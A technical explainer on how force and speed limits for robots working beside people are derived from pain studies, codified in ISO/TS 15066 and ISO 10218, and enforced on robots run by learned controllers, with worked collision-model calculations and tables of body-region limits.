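# Force and speed limits for robots with learned controllers: how they are set, certified and enforced

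## Robots that touch people and controllers that learn

When a robot works within reach of people, safety standards limit how hard it may press or strike them. These biomechanical limits set a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body, and engineers convert them into limits on the robot's speed. Traditionally, engineers programmed every motion in advance, and an inspector could check each one. A growing number of robots instead run a learned controller, a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. The same limits apply to these robots, but inspectors can no longer determine their motions by reading the program.

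In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a learned controller to make a UR3e, a small table-top robot arm, take a screw from a person's open palm. A gripper can hardly pick up something that small without touching the hand, so they treated contact as part of the task. In 360 handovers with 12 volunteers, the force on the hand stayed below 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram object. They took 50 newtons as the point where discomfort begins.

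The arm's low weight reduces the risk of injury, but it can still hurt a hand if it arrives fast enough or keeps pushing once the hand has nowhere to go. A factory also needs a way to limit the arm's force that works even when the camera misjudges the height of the palm by two centimetres or the worker flinches.

### Sharing a workspace

Power and force limiting (PFL) lets a robot share space with a worker and touch them, as long as the contact stays below the biomechanical limits. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes two ways to achieve this. A designer can choose a robot whose payload and speed are too low to give it the energy to do harm, or the control system can limit the forces, for instance with a torque sensor in every joint and logic that slows or stops the arm. That logic is a safety function, meaning that its failure would raise the risk of injury, so it must meet a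 reliability requirement. PFL robots usually run well below their maximum speeds and payloads. The arm must stop quickly after contact, and it must also carry too little energy to injure anyone at the moment it hits.

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) keeps a moving robot from touching people. A scanner or similar device monitors the area, and the robot slows as someone approaches and stops before they can touch. SSM would be useless for the screw on the palm, because the arm would stop before it reached the hand. In other tasks it combines well with PFL, and OSHA reports that the combination is common. The robot runs fast while nobody is near and slows to PFL speeds when somebody is.

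The other two modes are hand guiding, in which the worker steers the arm directly, and monitored stop, in which the robot stands still under power while a person is in its space. Of the four modes, only PFL accounts for physical contact between robot and person, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, which is why most of the argument about force limits is about PFL.

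The tolerable force depends on whether the body part can move away. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) defines quasi-static contact as contact in which the robot can clamp a body part against another part of the robot cell. In transient contact, the body part is not clamped and can recoil or retract. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, calls these two types of contact "clamping" and "bumping". For example, the same downward movement of a robot arm bumps a hand held in mid-air but clamps a hand resting on a steel bench.

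A real collision often has two phases. Zanella and colleagues describe a brief impact, governed by the masses involved, followed by a sustained push. ISO's 2016 text separates the two at half a second and allows higher forces in the short phase than in the long one. In practice, the long phase tends to determine the design. According to DGUV, clamping of the hands and lower arms is decisive in most cases, and the limiting factor is usually the pressure under an edge of the tool or workpiece.

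### Who answers for the contact

A new robot arm has no gripper and no task, so European machinery law treats it as partly completed machinery. The robot maker supplies it with a declaration of incorporation instead of the declaration of conformity used for finished machines. The integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working application, is responsible for the application's safety. It chooses the gripper and fixtures, assesses the risks, and supplies the CE mark and a type plate with its own name. DGUV notes that the robot maker's plate is not sufficient. An employer who does this work in-house takes on the integrator's duties.

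This division leaves most of the hard decisions to the integrator, because the harm depends on conditions the robot maker never sees. OSHA advises a separate risk assessment even for two applications in one plant with identical equipment, since one may be beside a walkway and the other beside a wall that the arm could clamp a person against. DGUV lists a program change among the events that can alter the contact loads and call for new measurements. Retraining a learned controller changes its motions at least as much as a new parts program would.

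### From ISO 10218 to ISO/TS 15066 and back

The main international standard, ISO 10218, is divided in the same way. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its integration into an application. The 2011 editions provided for people and robots working in the same space but gave little detail about the requirements. ISO added that detail in 2016 in a 33-page supplement, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which described the collaborative modes and listed force and pressure limits for the body in an annex. ISO said the field was still developing and expected the values for power and force limiting (PFL) to change.

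Nine years later, in February 2025, most of the specification's requirements were folded into the parent standard with the publication of its new Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025). Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223, by the count of ANSI, the American standards institute, while Part 1 grew from 50 to 95. ISO's catalogue still lists *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) as current, though due for revision. The United States has adopted the new ISO text as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, but OSHA's technical manual is still based on the 2012 edition. These inconsistencies matter less for contact safety, since Zanella and colleagues read the 2025 revision as reaffirming the core practice of 2016.

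Parts 1 and 2 no longer use the phrase "collaborative robot". BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, explains that this is because only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. Zanella and colleagues link the change to the danger that buyers will believe a "cobot" is safe by design and skimp on control measures. That worry seems fair. A UR3e with a rounded gripper and a screw is a different application from the same UR3e with a deburring blade, and no certificate for the arm could cover both.

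The influence of ISO 10218 extends beyond its scope. In Part 1, ISO (2025) describes the industrial environment as one where the public is excluded and the people present are working adults. Part 2 does not apply to consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, or medical uses, and it does not cover the mobility hazards of an arm mounted on a mobile platform. An arm that hands parts to a fitter is therefore covered, but it would not be if it ran the same controller in a home kitchen.

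### What a learned controller sends to the motors

A conventional robot program is close to a list of commands, such as moving to a point at a given speed and then closing the gripper. A learned controller computes each command from its current sensor readings. Some learned controllers are reinforcement-learning policies, which are trained through many attempts at a task, often in simulation, with a numerical reward for doing it well. Others are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motions.

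Learned controllers usually output a position. Zhang and Deng (2026), surveying the field in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, find that nearly all vision-language-action models, and nearly all controllers trained to imitate demonstrations, output target joint angles or a target pose for the gripper 5 to 50 times a second. A servo, which is a conventional feedback loop running up to 1,000 times a second, then converts the gap between the target and the actual position into motor torque. Mulkana and colleagues' controller outputs a small displacement along three axes, which further software converts into a velocity command.

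The spacing and timing of a controller's position targets imply a speed. If it issues 50 targets a second, spaced 5 millimetres apart, it is commanding 0.25 metres per second, whether or not it specifies a speed explicitly.

Only a minority of controllers command the motors more directly. A few walking robots have policies that output joint torques, and a few manipulation policies output a force, or a position and how stiffly to hold it. Single networks also now control more of the robot. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes one policy that takes in cameras, fingertip touch and body sensing and controls every joint from the legs to the fingers.

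When a robot touches a worker's hand, the servo deserves as much attention as the network above it. Its torque grows with the distance between the arm and its target, even when an obstacle is in the way. If the controller places the target two centimetres below the surface of the palm, the arm reaches the skin and the servo keeps pushing, harder as the error grows, until something yields or a limit trips. Many controllers also issue their targets in chunks covering half a second to two seconds, all computed from one observation of the scene. Zhang and Deng point out that if the worker moves the hand during a chunk, only the servo responds, and it keeps following the old targets.

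This causes an integrator little trouble when the robot's motions are known beforehand, as they largely are with a fixed program. OSHA calls a robot's movement predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay constant, though it warns that complex programs contain rare movements that surprise people. When the path is well planned, the integrator knows where the arm will go and can therefore limit force measurements to a few selected contact situations, which DGUV accepts for a typical PFL system.

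With a learned controller, the arm's path depends on the inputs, and there are too many combinations of inputs to test them all. The controller in the handover scene is among the simplest. It takes nine numbers as input: the gripper's position, the hand's position and the gripper's velocity, each along three axes. Dividing each number's range into a hundred coarse steps gives 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take some 32 million years to check at a thousand per second. A controller that works from camera images has many thousands of inputs. Testers can sample the combinations and count how often the controller presses too hard. This gives a useful failure rate, but an integrator cannot determine the worst motion the arm will ever make from a sample.

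### One limit, written two ways

Suppose an integrator wants the arm to stay at or below 0.25 metres per second near the hand. OSHA gives this speed as the maximum for a robot in manual mode, when the person teaching it may be standing within its reach. The integrator can put the limit in two places.

It can go between the controller and the motors. A component there that checks each request, and may change or block it, is a safety layer. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, describe such filters as making the smallest change to a command that keeps it admissible. A clamp is a safety layer that reduces or replaces a request that would break the limit and passes every other request unchanged. For a requested velocity v with speed |v|, the rule is:

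- if |v| ≤ 0.25, send v
- if |v| > 0.25, send v × 0.25 / |v|

The rule leaves a request for 0.20 metres per second unchanged. It multiplies a request for 0.40 by 0.625, so the arm moves in the same direction at 0.25 metres per second. The rule runs on every cycle and does not depend on how the controller arrived at its request.

The other place is the training objective, the score that the controller learns to maximise. The integrator, or more likely whoever trains the controller, subtracts a penalty for speeding:

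score = task reward − λ × max(0, |v| − 0.25)

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for speeding. With λ = 10, each step at 0.40 metres per second loses 1.5 points, and a step at 0.20 loses nothing. Over many attempts the controller shifts towards motions that score better, which generally means slowing down wherever the penalty outweighs the gain from arriving sooner. This limit is part of the objective, which is used only in training. Unless somebody adds a separate check, nothing on the working robot compares its speed with 0.25 metres per second.

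Mulkana and colleagues penalised force while training their handover arm and limited kinetic energy on the physical robot. In training, the safety part of the reward fell by one point (before weighting) for every newton on the hand, and turned negative above 50 newtons. On the robot, a shield scales down any velocity whose kinetic energy would exceed 0.30 joules. They assign the moving end of the arm a mass of 0.93 kilograms, so the speed limit is about 0.8 metres per second. Both measures were in place when the arm was tested with volunteers, so the result of less than 10 newtons is due to the combination.

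## How pain measurements became force and pressure limits

A clamp and a penalty term both need a numerical limit. The limits in use today began with a literature search by BGIA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, now called IFA. BGIA (2009) divided the body into 15 regions and set limits on clamping force, impact force and pressure for each. The limits for the hand and fingers were 135 newtons, 180 newtons and 60 newtons per square centimetre. The institute took these values from published data on strain and injury. It then confirmed them with spot checks in the laboratory, according to KANBrief (2010), a German newsletter on safety standards.

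BGIA set its limits to allow bruises but prevent bleeding wounds, fractures and any injury above grade 1, the mildest grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale that trauma doctors use. It called the limits orientation values and expected research to change them. It also required the people working beside the robot to be healthy, and let the works doctor decide who qualified.

### One hundred volunteers in Mainz

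BGIA had little data to work from, because nobody had systematically measured how hard one can press on different parts of the body before it hurts. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, took these measurements at the University of Mainz under the accident insurers' project number FP-0317. They recruited 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 (median 31.5), of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in metalworking companies.

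Each volunteer sat or stood in supports that kept the body part still. A machine pushed a square probe with rounded edges, about the size of a thumbnail (1.9 square centimetres), straight into the skin. The force rose by 5 newtons per second, or by 2 at the temple, jaw muscle and neck muscle, where the researchers were more cautious. When the pressure first became painful, the volunteer pressed a button and the probe withdrew. A thin film on the probe recorded how the pressure varied across its face. The researchers did this three times at each of 29 locations, but left out the chest muscle in women.

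Pain thresholds varied widely among the volunteers. At the jaw muscle the median threshold was 15 newtons, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain by 9 newtons and another tenth felt none until the force exceeded 26. At the index fingertip of the weaker hand the median was 58 newtons, with a tenth feeling pain by 35 and another tenth only above 102. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds on average, and age made little difference.

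A limit has to be a single number, so one point in this spread had to be chosen. As Behrens and Pliske (2019) explain in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, DGUV and ISO chose the third quartile, the value that only a quarter of the pain thresholds exceed. At that load, three quarters of the sample have already reported pain, so the choice is less cautious than it may seem. The limit still protects people because the pain is slight and begins at loads below those that cause injury.

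### The limits by body region

The table gives the limits that ISO published in 2016. The forces come from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023), which reproduces them from the specification. The pressures are the Mainz values listed by Behrens and Pliske, grouped here by region. Where measured locations within a region have different limits, the table shows the range.

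| Body region | Quasi-static force (N) | Quasi-static pressure (N/cm²) | Transient multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | none |
| Face | 65 | 110 | none |
| Neck | 150 | 140–210 | 2 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160–210 | 2 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 2 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 2 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 210 | 2 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 190–220 | 2 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 180–190 | 2 |
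| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 2 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | 2 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 210–220 | 2 |

The multiplier applies to both force and pressure. A robot may press on a hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, for as long as the contact lasts. It may strike the hand with a peak force of up to 280 newtons if the hand is free to recoil.

The quasi-static pressure limits come from the Mainz volunteers, while the force limits are almost exactly the clamping forces that BGIA had collected from the literature seven years earlier. Nine of the twelve forces are identical, the neck and hand values are 5 newtons higher, and the lower-leg value is 10 newtons lower. Behrens and Pliske describe all the limits as marking the onset of pain, and add that most were provisional because ISO had no complete set of verified values. Judging by the numbers, though,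 the force limits still reflect BGIA's older aim of preventing injury. The Mainz team could not have supplied force limits, because the force at which pain begins depends on the size of the contact, and they used only one small probe.

### Why force and pressure both count

A contact has to satisfy both the force limit and the pressure limit, because a small, hard edge and a broad, soft pad cause pain in different ways. Behrens and Pliske explain that the spinal cord adds up the pain signals from the nerve endings in an area and passes them on once the total exceeds a threshold. The total can exceed the threshold through a few strong signals, as with an edge, or many weak ones, as with a pad.

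If the pressure is even across a contact area A, the highest permitted force is the smaller of two quantities:

permitted force = min(pressure limit × A, force limit)

For the palm, the force limit is 140 newtons and the pressure limit is 260 newtons per square centimetre. The robot must meet both, so the pressure limit is the stricter one when the contact area is smaller than about 0.54 square centimetres, and the force limit is stricter for larger areas. If the padded side of a robot arm touches the palm over 10 square centimetres, the pressure limit alone would allow 2,600 newtons, but the force limit allows only 140. If the tip of a screwdriver touches it over 0.1 square centimetres, the pressure limit allows only 26 newtons.

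Pressure is rarely even, however, and the limit applies to its peak. In the Mainz tests, pressure rose towards the edges and corners of the probe. At the fingertip, the median force of 58 newtons gave an average pressure of about 31 newtons per square centimetre, but the median peak was 185, six times as much. An integrator who divides force by area will approve tools that cause pain. For example, a flat, square tool face of 1.9 square centimetres pressing on a palm with 140 newtons averages 74 newtons per square centimetre, which is well inside the limit, but the peak would be far outside it if it were again six times the average.

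### The factor of two

People can take more force in a brief blow than in a sustained squeeze. Experiments in Japan showed this in the 1990s, and ISO turned it into a rule of thumb. According to Zanella and colleagues, the specification sets the transient limits to at least twice the quasi-static ones. They also report that both research efforts behind the table considered only slow, sustained contact. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes the factors used before the later impact tests as estimates.

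The estimate of two was generous compared with BGIA's 2009 limits, which were 1.0 to 1.5 times as high for impact as for clamping. The ratio was 1.0 for the front of the neck, 1.3 for the hand and 1.5 for the chest.

ISO's 2016 specification gives no transient limits for the skull, forehead and face. It requires integrators to avoid contact with these regions, and with the eyes, ears and larynx, wherever reasonably practicable, so a limit for blows to the face would have made little sense. The anatomy supports this, since the bone at the temple is very thin and has little tissue over it, which is why the Mainz team slowed their probe there.

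### What later tests found

Between 2015 and 2019 the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, tested the estimates on volunteers in two further projects, FP-0411 and FP-0430, for the accident insurers. DGUV (2018) reported after the first project that it had impact limits for 21 body parts. Behrens and Pliske's report covers the complete series, with groups of 11 to 41 people and about 29,000 individual results.

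For clamping, the researchers used the same machine design as the Mainz team. For impacts, they built a pendulum, loaded it to about 6 or 16 kilograms, and swung it at the volunteer a little faster each time until the volunteer said stop. They took the midpoint between the last painless blow and the first painful one as the threshold. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so that they could not tense their muscles just before the blow. The researchers ran every test with two probes, a square aluminium one with rounded edges and a broader one of soft foam. The foam probe provided measured force limits for blunt contact, which the Mainz study had lacked.

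The next table compares the 2016 force limits with the third quartiles that Behrens and Pliske measured with the blunt probe.

| Body region | Quasi-static, 2016 (N) | Quasi-static, measured (N) | Transient, 2016 (N) | Transient, measured (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 70–100 | 420 | 110–200 |
| Chest | 140 | 60–90 | 280 | 110–120 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 80 |
| Upper arms | 150 | 70–100 | 300 | 130–160 |
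| Lower arms | 160 | 90–110 | 320 | 150–190 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 130–190 | 280 | 250–480 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 150 | 260 | 270–280 |

The old limits are consistent with the pain measurements for the hands and lower legs. For the trunk and arms, they are well above the point at which most volunteers felt pain. A blow to the chest can be more than twice as hard as the measured pain threshold and still comply. This would be expected if the force limits came from injury data, and it doesn't show that 280 newtons injures a chest. But an integrator who tells workers that a robot that meets the limits won't cause them pain is wrong for much of the body.

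The factor of two matches the measurements about as well. Behrens and Pliske measured ratios of transient to quasi-static force from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the index finger. Only 11 of the 28 locations they tested reach 2.0, and eight of those are on the hand. The ratio at the breastbone is 1.2. The ratios at the forehead, temple and jaw muscle are between 1.1 and 1.4, so ISO was right not to double the limits for the head.

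The pressure limits are in more doubt. As a check, the Magdeburg team repeated the Mainz clamping test on a control group of 11 people. The forces at which pain began were fairly similar to those in Mainz, but the peak pressures were often far lower. The third quartile was about 70 newtons per square centimetre at the palm, against 260 in Mainz, and 30 at the jaw muscle, against 110. Over the shin, where bone lies just under the skin, the pressures from the two studies agreed. Behrens and Pliske do not believe the Mainz pressures are people's real pain thresholds, and they recommend their own for future standards.

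Since the forces roughly agree, the difference probably lies in how the two teams calculated the peak pressures. Neither could fit sensors to the corners of the probe, where the pressure is highest. The Mainz team continued the rising trend from the neighbouring sensors into the corner. The Magdeburg team drew a straight line between the sensors on either side, which can never give a value above the higher of the two readings. These methods would raise the Mainz figures and lower the Magdeburg ones, though they may not account for a gap of nearly four to one. Eleven people is also a small sample for estimating a quartile. Still, a South Korean study completed in 2019 reached results similar to those of Behrens and Pliske. This is presumably the work of Park and colleagues, whom *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* credits with repeating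 the Mainz experiment.

If the lower pressures are right, a tool edge that barely meets today's palm limit exerts nearly four times the pressure it should. This matters more than any error in the trunk force limits, because contact between a hand and an edge is far more common than contact between a robot and someone's chest.

Later studies have added detail without settling this. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han and colleagues, 2022) tested adults aged 19 to 59 and recorded both the onset of pain and the most pain they could bear. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 adults aged 19 to 32 by striking them at two places on the body with two shapes of impactor. Its results can be used to check the table at those two locations, but the table covers 29, so they cannot replace it.

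### Pain or injury

One reason to use pain as the criterion is practical, since an ethics committee will let researchers press on a volunteer until it hurts slightly, but not until the volunteer is injured. Pain also leaves a margin before serious injury. In 12,047 presses, the Mainz team saw 16 small bruises, in ten people, and the other skin changes were mostly redness that faded within minutes. The Magdeburg team insured its volunteers, and the insurer never had to settle a claim.

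The margin varies across the body. The Magdeburg doctors refused to allow tests on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it and a volunteer might faint and fall. Behrens and Pliske therefore had to estimate the neck limit by adding 10% to the jaw-muscle limit, the difference between the two sites in the Mainz data. The proposed neck limit is thus an estimated pain threshold, even though the neck was where the doctors worried most about harm that has little to do with pain.

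Researchers can study injury on animals and on stand-ins for human tissue. *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Settings* (Samarathunga, Valori and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests on live pigs, rabbit forearms and pig skin. In one, researchers dropped weights on skin from miniature pigs and found that the depth of the damage grew in proportion to the force. At 100 newtons or less, the damage did not reach the dermis, the layer under the surface. Every transient force limit in the 2016 table is higher than 100 newtons, but the comparison means little without the shape of the impactor, because a force that cuts when applied by an edge can be harmless when spread over a pad.

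DGUV sets the permitted severity at either the onset of pain or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a small bruise, depending on the collision risk found in the assessment. This rule seems sensible insofar as it holds routine contact to the stricter standard and allows a bruise only in a rare accident. It is harder to apply to a learned controller, because the integrator can only estimate the rate of contact from samples.

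### Who was not tested, and what repetition does

Muttray and colleagues excluded anyone who was pregnant, had a clotting disorder, osteoporosis, a skin disease or chronic pain, or took blood thinners or painkillers. They rejected 11 applicants for conditions such as diabetes, depression and loss of feeling after a slipped disc. These exclusions were reasonable in an experiment, but people with all of these conditions work in factories. Someone on blood thinners may bruise before feeling pain, and someone with nerve damage may not feel it in time to pull away. Muttray's team warns that its thresholds cannot readily be applied to people who are ill. BGIA at least acknowledged the problem by specifying that only healthy people should work beside the robot.

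The researchers also did not press on the eyes, the larynx or women's breasts, and they skipped the feet because workers wear safety shoes. BGIA had given the front of the neck a limit of 35 newtons, the lowest in its table. The 2016 list has a single force limit for the neck, 150 newtons, which would be dangerous to apply to the larynx.

Some healthy people are very sensitive. The lowest threshold that Behrens and Pliske recorded for a blunt probe on the palm of the weaker hand was 6.4 newtons, compared with a median of 100. Mulkana and colleagues kept handover forces below 10 newtons, which is gentle by any standard in the table, but a force just under 10 newtons would still exceed that lowest threshold.

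Little is known about repeated contact. All 16 bruises in the Mainz study appeared in or after the second round of measurements, at places where the probe had already pressed at least once. The team withdrew one woman whose thigh and calf bruised after the second round. Behrens and Pliske, who struck volunteers repeatedly on the same spot, say earlier research does not clearly show that repeated blows leave the pain threshold unchanged. Samarathunga and colleagues say the cumulative effects of repeated contact still need study. An arm that puts a part into a worker's hand once a minute touches that hand 480 times in an eight-hour shift, but the limits are based on a few presses per location.

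### Annex M and the next revision

The limits now appear in Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 and seem to be unchanged. Samarathunga and colleagues describe the 2025 thresholds as based on the 2016 specification, with the same 29 locations. Individual figures could still have changed, so an integrator should take the numbers from the annex itself. There is little sign, however, that ISO adopted the much lower Magdeburg values. DGUV says the results have gone to the standards committees for the next revision.

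Annex M is informative, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. By contrast, the annexes on separation distances for speed and separation monitoring (SSM) and on the performance of safety functions are normative, according to the contents list in BSI's edition. The main text, which is binding on anyone claiming to follow the standard, has clauses on power and force limiting (PFL) and on verifying biomechanical limits. An integrator therefore has to address these limits but has some freedom in choosing their values.

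Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a machine that meets its normative clauses is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Machinery Directive. The presumption does not extend to an informative annex, so an integrator cannot treat meeting the Annex M limits as legal proof of safety. Integrators are free to use the lower Magdeburg pressures for a tool with an edge and can easily defend that choice, but justifying higher limits than Annex M's would take evidence that few of them have.

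ISO has started work on a replacement, ISO 15066-1, which will cover biomechanical thresholds and data for physical contact with "robots or moving machine parts". DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, the German standards body's entry for the project, lists the 2016 specification as the previous edition and gives a start date of 23 June 2025, a few months after the new Part 2 came out. A dedicated ISO working group on biomechanical data and validation methods is responsible for the project. DIN lists it as an approved work item, which means ISO has agreed to write the standard but does not yet have a draft that integrators can design to.

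## How a force limit becomes a speed limit

A robot exerts no force on a person until it touches them, so a clamp cannot check a learned controller's commands against a force limit while the arm is still moving through the air. Contact leaves little time to react. In ISO's contact model, the force of a light arm hitting a free hand peaks about four milliseconds after the first touch, which is only about four cycles of a servo running 1,000 times a second. Integrators therefore limit how fast the arm may be moving when it makes contact. ISO's 2016 specification gives a formula for this speed limit, based on a model simple enough to work through by hand.

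### Two masses and a spring

The model treats a collision as two blocks with a spring between them. One block has the robot's effective mass, m_R, and the other has the body part's effective mass, m_H. The spring represents the soft tissue, and its stiffness k is the force needed per unit of compression. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from this model.

The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. The spring compresses until both blocks are moving at the same speed, v*. If nothing else pushes on them, their total momentum stays the same:

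m_R × v = (m_R + m_H) × v*

At that moment the two blocks have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is:

½ × m_R × v² − ½ × (m_R + m_H) × v*² = ½ × μ × v²

where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy is now in the spring. A spring under force F stores F² / 2k, so the peak force is F = v × √(k × μ), and the highest speed that keeps it within the limit F_max is:

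v_max = F_max / √(k × μ)

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 5.545 kilograms hits a free hand at 1 metre per second. ISO gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The arm arrives with 2.77 joules of kinetic energy. At maximum compression, the arm and hand move together at 0.90 metres per second with a combined kinetic energy of 2.50 joules, which leaves 0.27 joules in the tissue. That energy compresses the hand by 2.7 millimetres, with a force of about 200 newtons. The tissue absorbs only a tenth of the arm's energy because the hand is light and quickly picks up speed.

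ISO and several earlier papers derived the formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not spring apart. Real collisions are partly elastic, so critics have suspected that the formula is too cautious. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks at maximum compression, before any rebound begins.

Their derivation still ignores damping in the tissue. It also assumes that the motors add no force during the impact, so the resulting speed limit doesn't cover an arm that moves slowly up to a hand on a bench and then keeps pushing. Such an arm can exceed the force limit, so the integrator has to limit sustained force separately.

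### Stiffness and mass across the body

The next table gives the stiffness and effective mass of each body region in the 2016 specification, as reproduced by Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi. The last two columns show the formula's results for a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-jointed arm common in research, using the 5.545 kilograms that Zanella and colleagues calculate for it without a gripper. The "free" column uses the transient force limits, and the "trapped" column uses the quasi-static limits and assumes that the body part cannot move.

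| Body region | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Panda speed, free (m/s) | Panda speed, trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 150 | 4.4 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Face | 75 | 4.4 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Neck | 50 | 1.2 | 1.35 | 0.28 |
| Back and shoulders | 35 | 40 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| Chest | 25 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Abdomen | 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Pelvis | 25 | 40 | 1.03 | 0.48 |
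| Upper arms and elbows | 30 | 3 | 1.24 | 0.37 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 40 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.34 |
| Hands and fingers | 75 | 0.6 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| Thighs and knees | 50 | 75 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Lower legs | 60 | 75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

For the face, the reduced mass is 2.45 kilograms and the force limit is 65 newtons, so the Panda may move at up to 0.15 metres per second on contact. For a free hand, the reduced mass is 0.54 kilograms and the force limit is 280 newtons, which allows 1.39 metres per second. The two regions have the same stiffness. The hand's speed limit is nine times higher because its force limit is about four times higher and its lower reduced mass roughly doubles the permitted speed again. An integrator who cannot tell whether the arm might hit the face or the hand has to use the speed for the face.

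The neck figure of 1.35 metres per second is not safe for the larynx, because it comes from the single limit for the whole neck.

The mass ISO assigns to a body part can include some or all of the rest of the body. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but Zanella and colleagues explain that ISO gives it 2 kilograms because some of the upper arm and shoulder recoils with it. ISO gives thighs and lower legs the mass of a whole person, because someone standing on a leg cannot pull it away. ISO scaled the values from reference data in a 1988 report on male military aviators. For most people with lighter hands and arms, the values are conservative in a free collision, because a lighter hand gives way more easily.

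### Why a published hand speed is higher

Zanella and colleagues also publish speeds for the Panda, and theirs for the hand is much higher than the 1.39 metres per second the formula gives. Their table gives an average of 2.21 metres per second over many postures, and the speed for the fixed mass of 5.545 kilograms is 90% of that, or about 1.99.

Putting 1.99 metres per second back into the formula gives a peak force of 400 newtons, well above the hand's limit of 280. Nine of the table's twelve rows agree with the specification's force limits, so the formula is not the cause. The most likely explanation is that the hand row is based on a pressure limit. Elsewhere in the article, the team converts pressure limits into force limits by multiplying them by the contact area, and gives 1 square centimetre as the usual nominal area. A pressure limit of 200 newtons per square centimetre, which is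 within the range for the hand, would then give a force limit of 200 newtons, or 400 after doubling for a transient contact.

This is a reconstruction, since the article does not list the forces behind the table. It fits the other two rows that disagree reasonably well. The skull row implies 120 newtons instead of 130, and the chest row implies about 310 instead of 280. Pressures within the ranges for those regions would give both values. Whatever caused the disagreement, the force limit applies alongside the pressure limit, so an integrator should use 1.39 metres per second for the hand.

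The same issue affects Zanella and colleagues' more general claim that the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so that doubling the area from 1 to 2 square centimetres allows the robot to move twice as fast. They treat the tabulated forces as pressure limits applied to 1 square centimetre. That cannot be true in general, because the face's pressure limit would give 110 newtons over that area, while its force limit is 65 newtons. Most of the force limits come from older BGIA values.

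For small contacts, doubling the contact area does double the permitted speed. The transient pressure limit for a free palm is 520 newtons per square centimetre. If the pressure were perfectly even, a tip of 0.1 square centimetres could exert 52 newtons, which limits the Panda to 0.26 metres per second, and a tip of 0.2 square centimetres would allow 0.52 metres per second. At about 0.54 square centimetres, the permitted force reaches the 280-newton force limit and the speed reaches 1.39 metres per second. A larger contact area doesn't raise the permitted speed any further. Doubling the speed for a 2-square-centimetre pad would exert 560 newtons on the hand, twice the force limit.

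DGUV (2019) applies the pressure limits to semi-sharp surfaces and the force limits to blunt ones. Rounding off a tool's edge therefore noticeably raises the permitted speed, while adding padding to an already blunt arm helps only if the padding also reduces the force of the impact. Real tools concentrate pressure at their edges, so they need a contact area of more than 0.54 square centimetres before the force limit becomes the stricter of the two.

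### How heavy is a robot arm?

ISO calculates the robot's effective mass as the payload, including the gripper, plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. The formula leaves out the arm's posture and the direction of impact, both of which can change the effective mass by a factor of several.

A uniform 6-kilogram bar, hinged at one end, shows the problem. The rule gives it an effective mass of 3 kilograms. Its actual effective mass is 2 kilograms if the free end swings into something, and 8 kilograms if the bar hits something halfway along its length. If something pushes on the free end straight towards the hinge, the bar cannot give way, and its effective mass is in theory infinite. A robot arm stretched out straight behaves the same way.

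Roboticists usually calculate the effective mass m_u with a formula that Oussama Khatib published in 1995:

1 / m_u = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here u is the direction of contact, M describes how the arm's mass resists joint movement in its current posture, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. In their 2022 paper on ISO/TS 15066, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues used this formula to calculate an effective mass of 2.9 kilograms for a Panda arm, compared with 5.54 kilograms by ISO's rule. In earlier pendulum tests on a Panda and a KUKA arm, the same group found that this kind of calculation came within 8% of the measured mass, while the error in ISO's rule could be large enough to affect safety.

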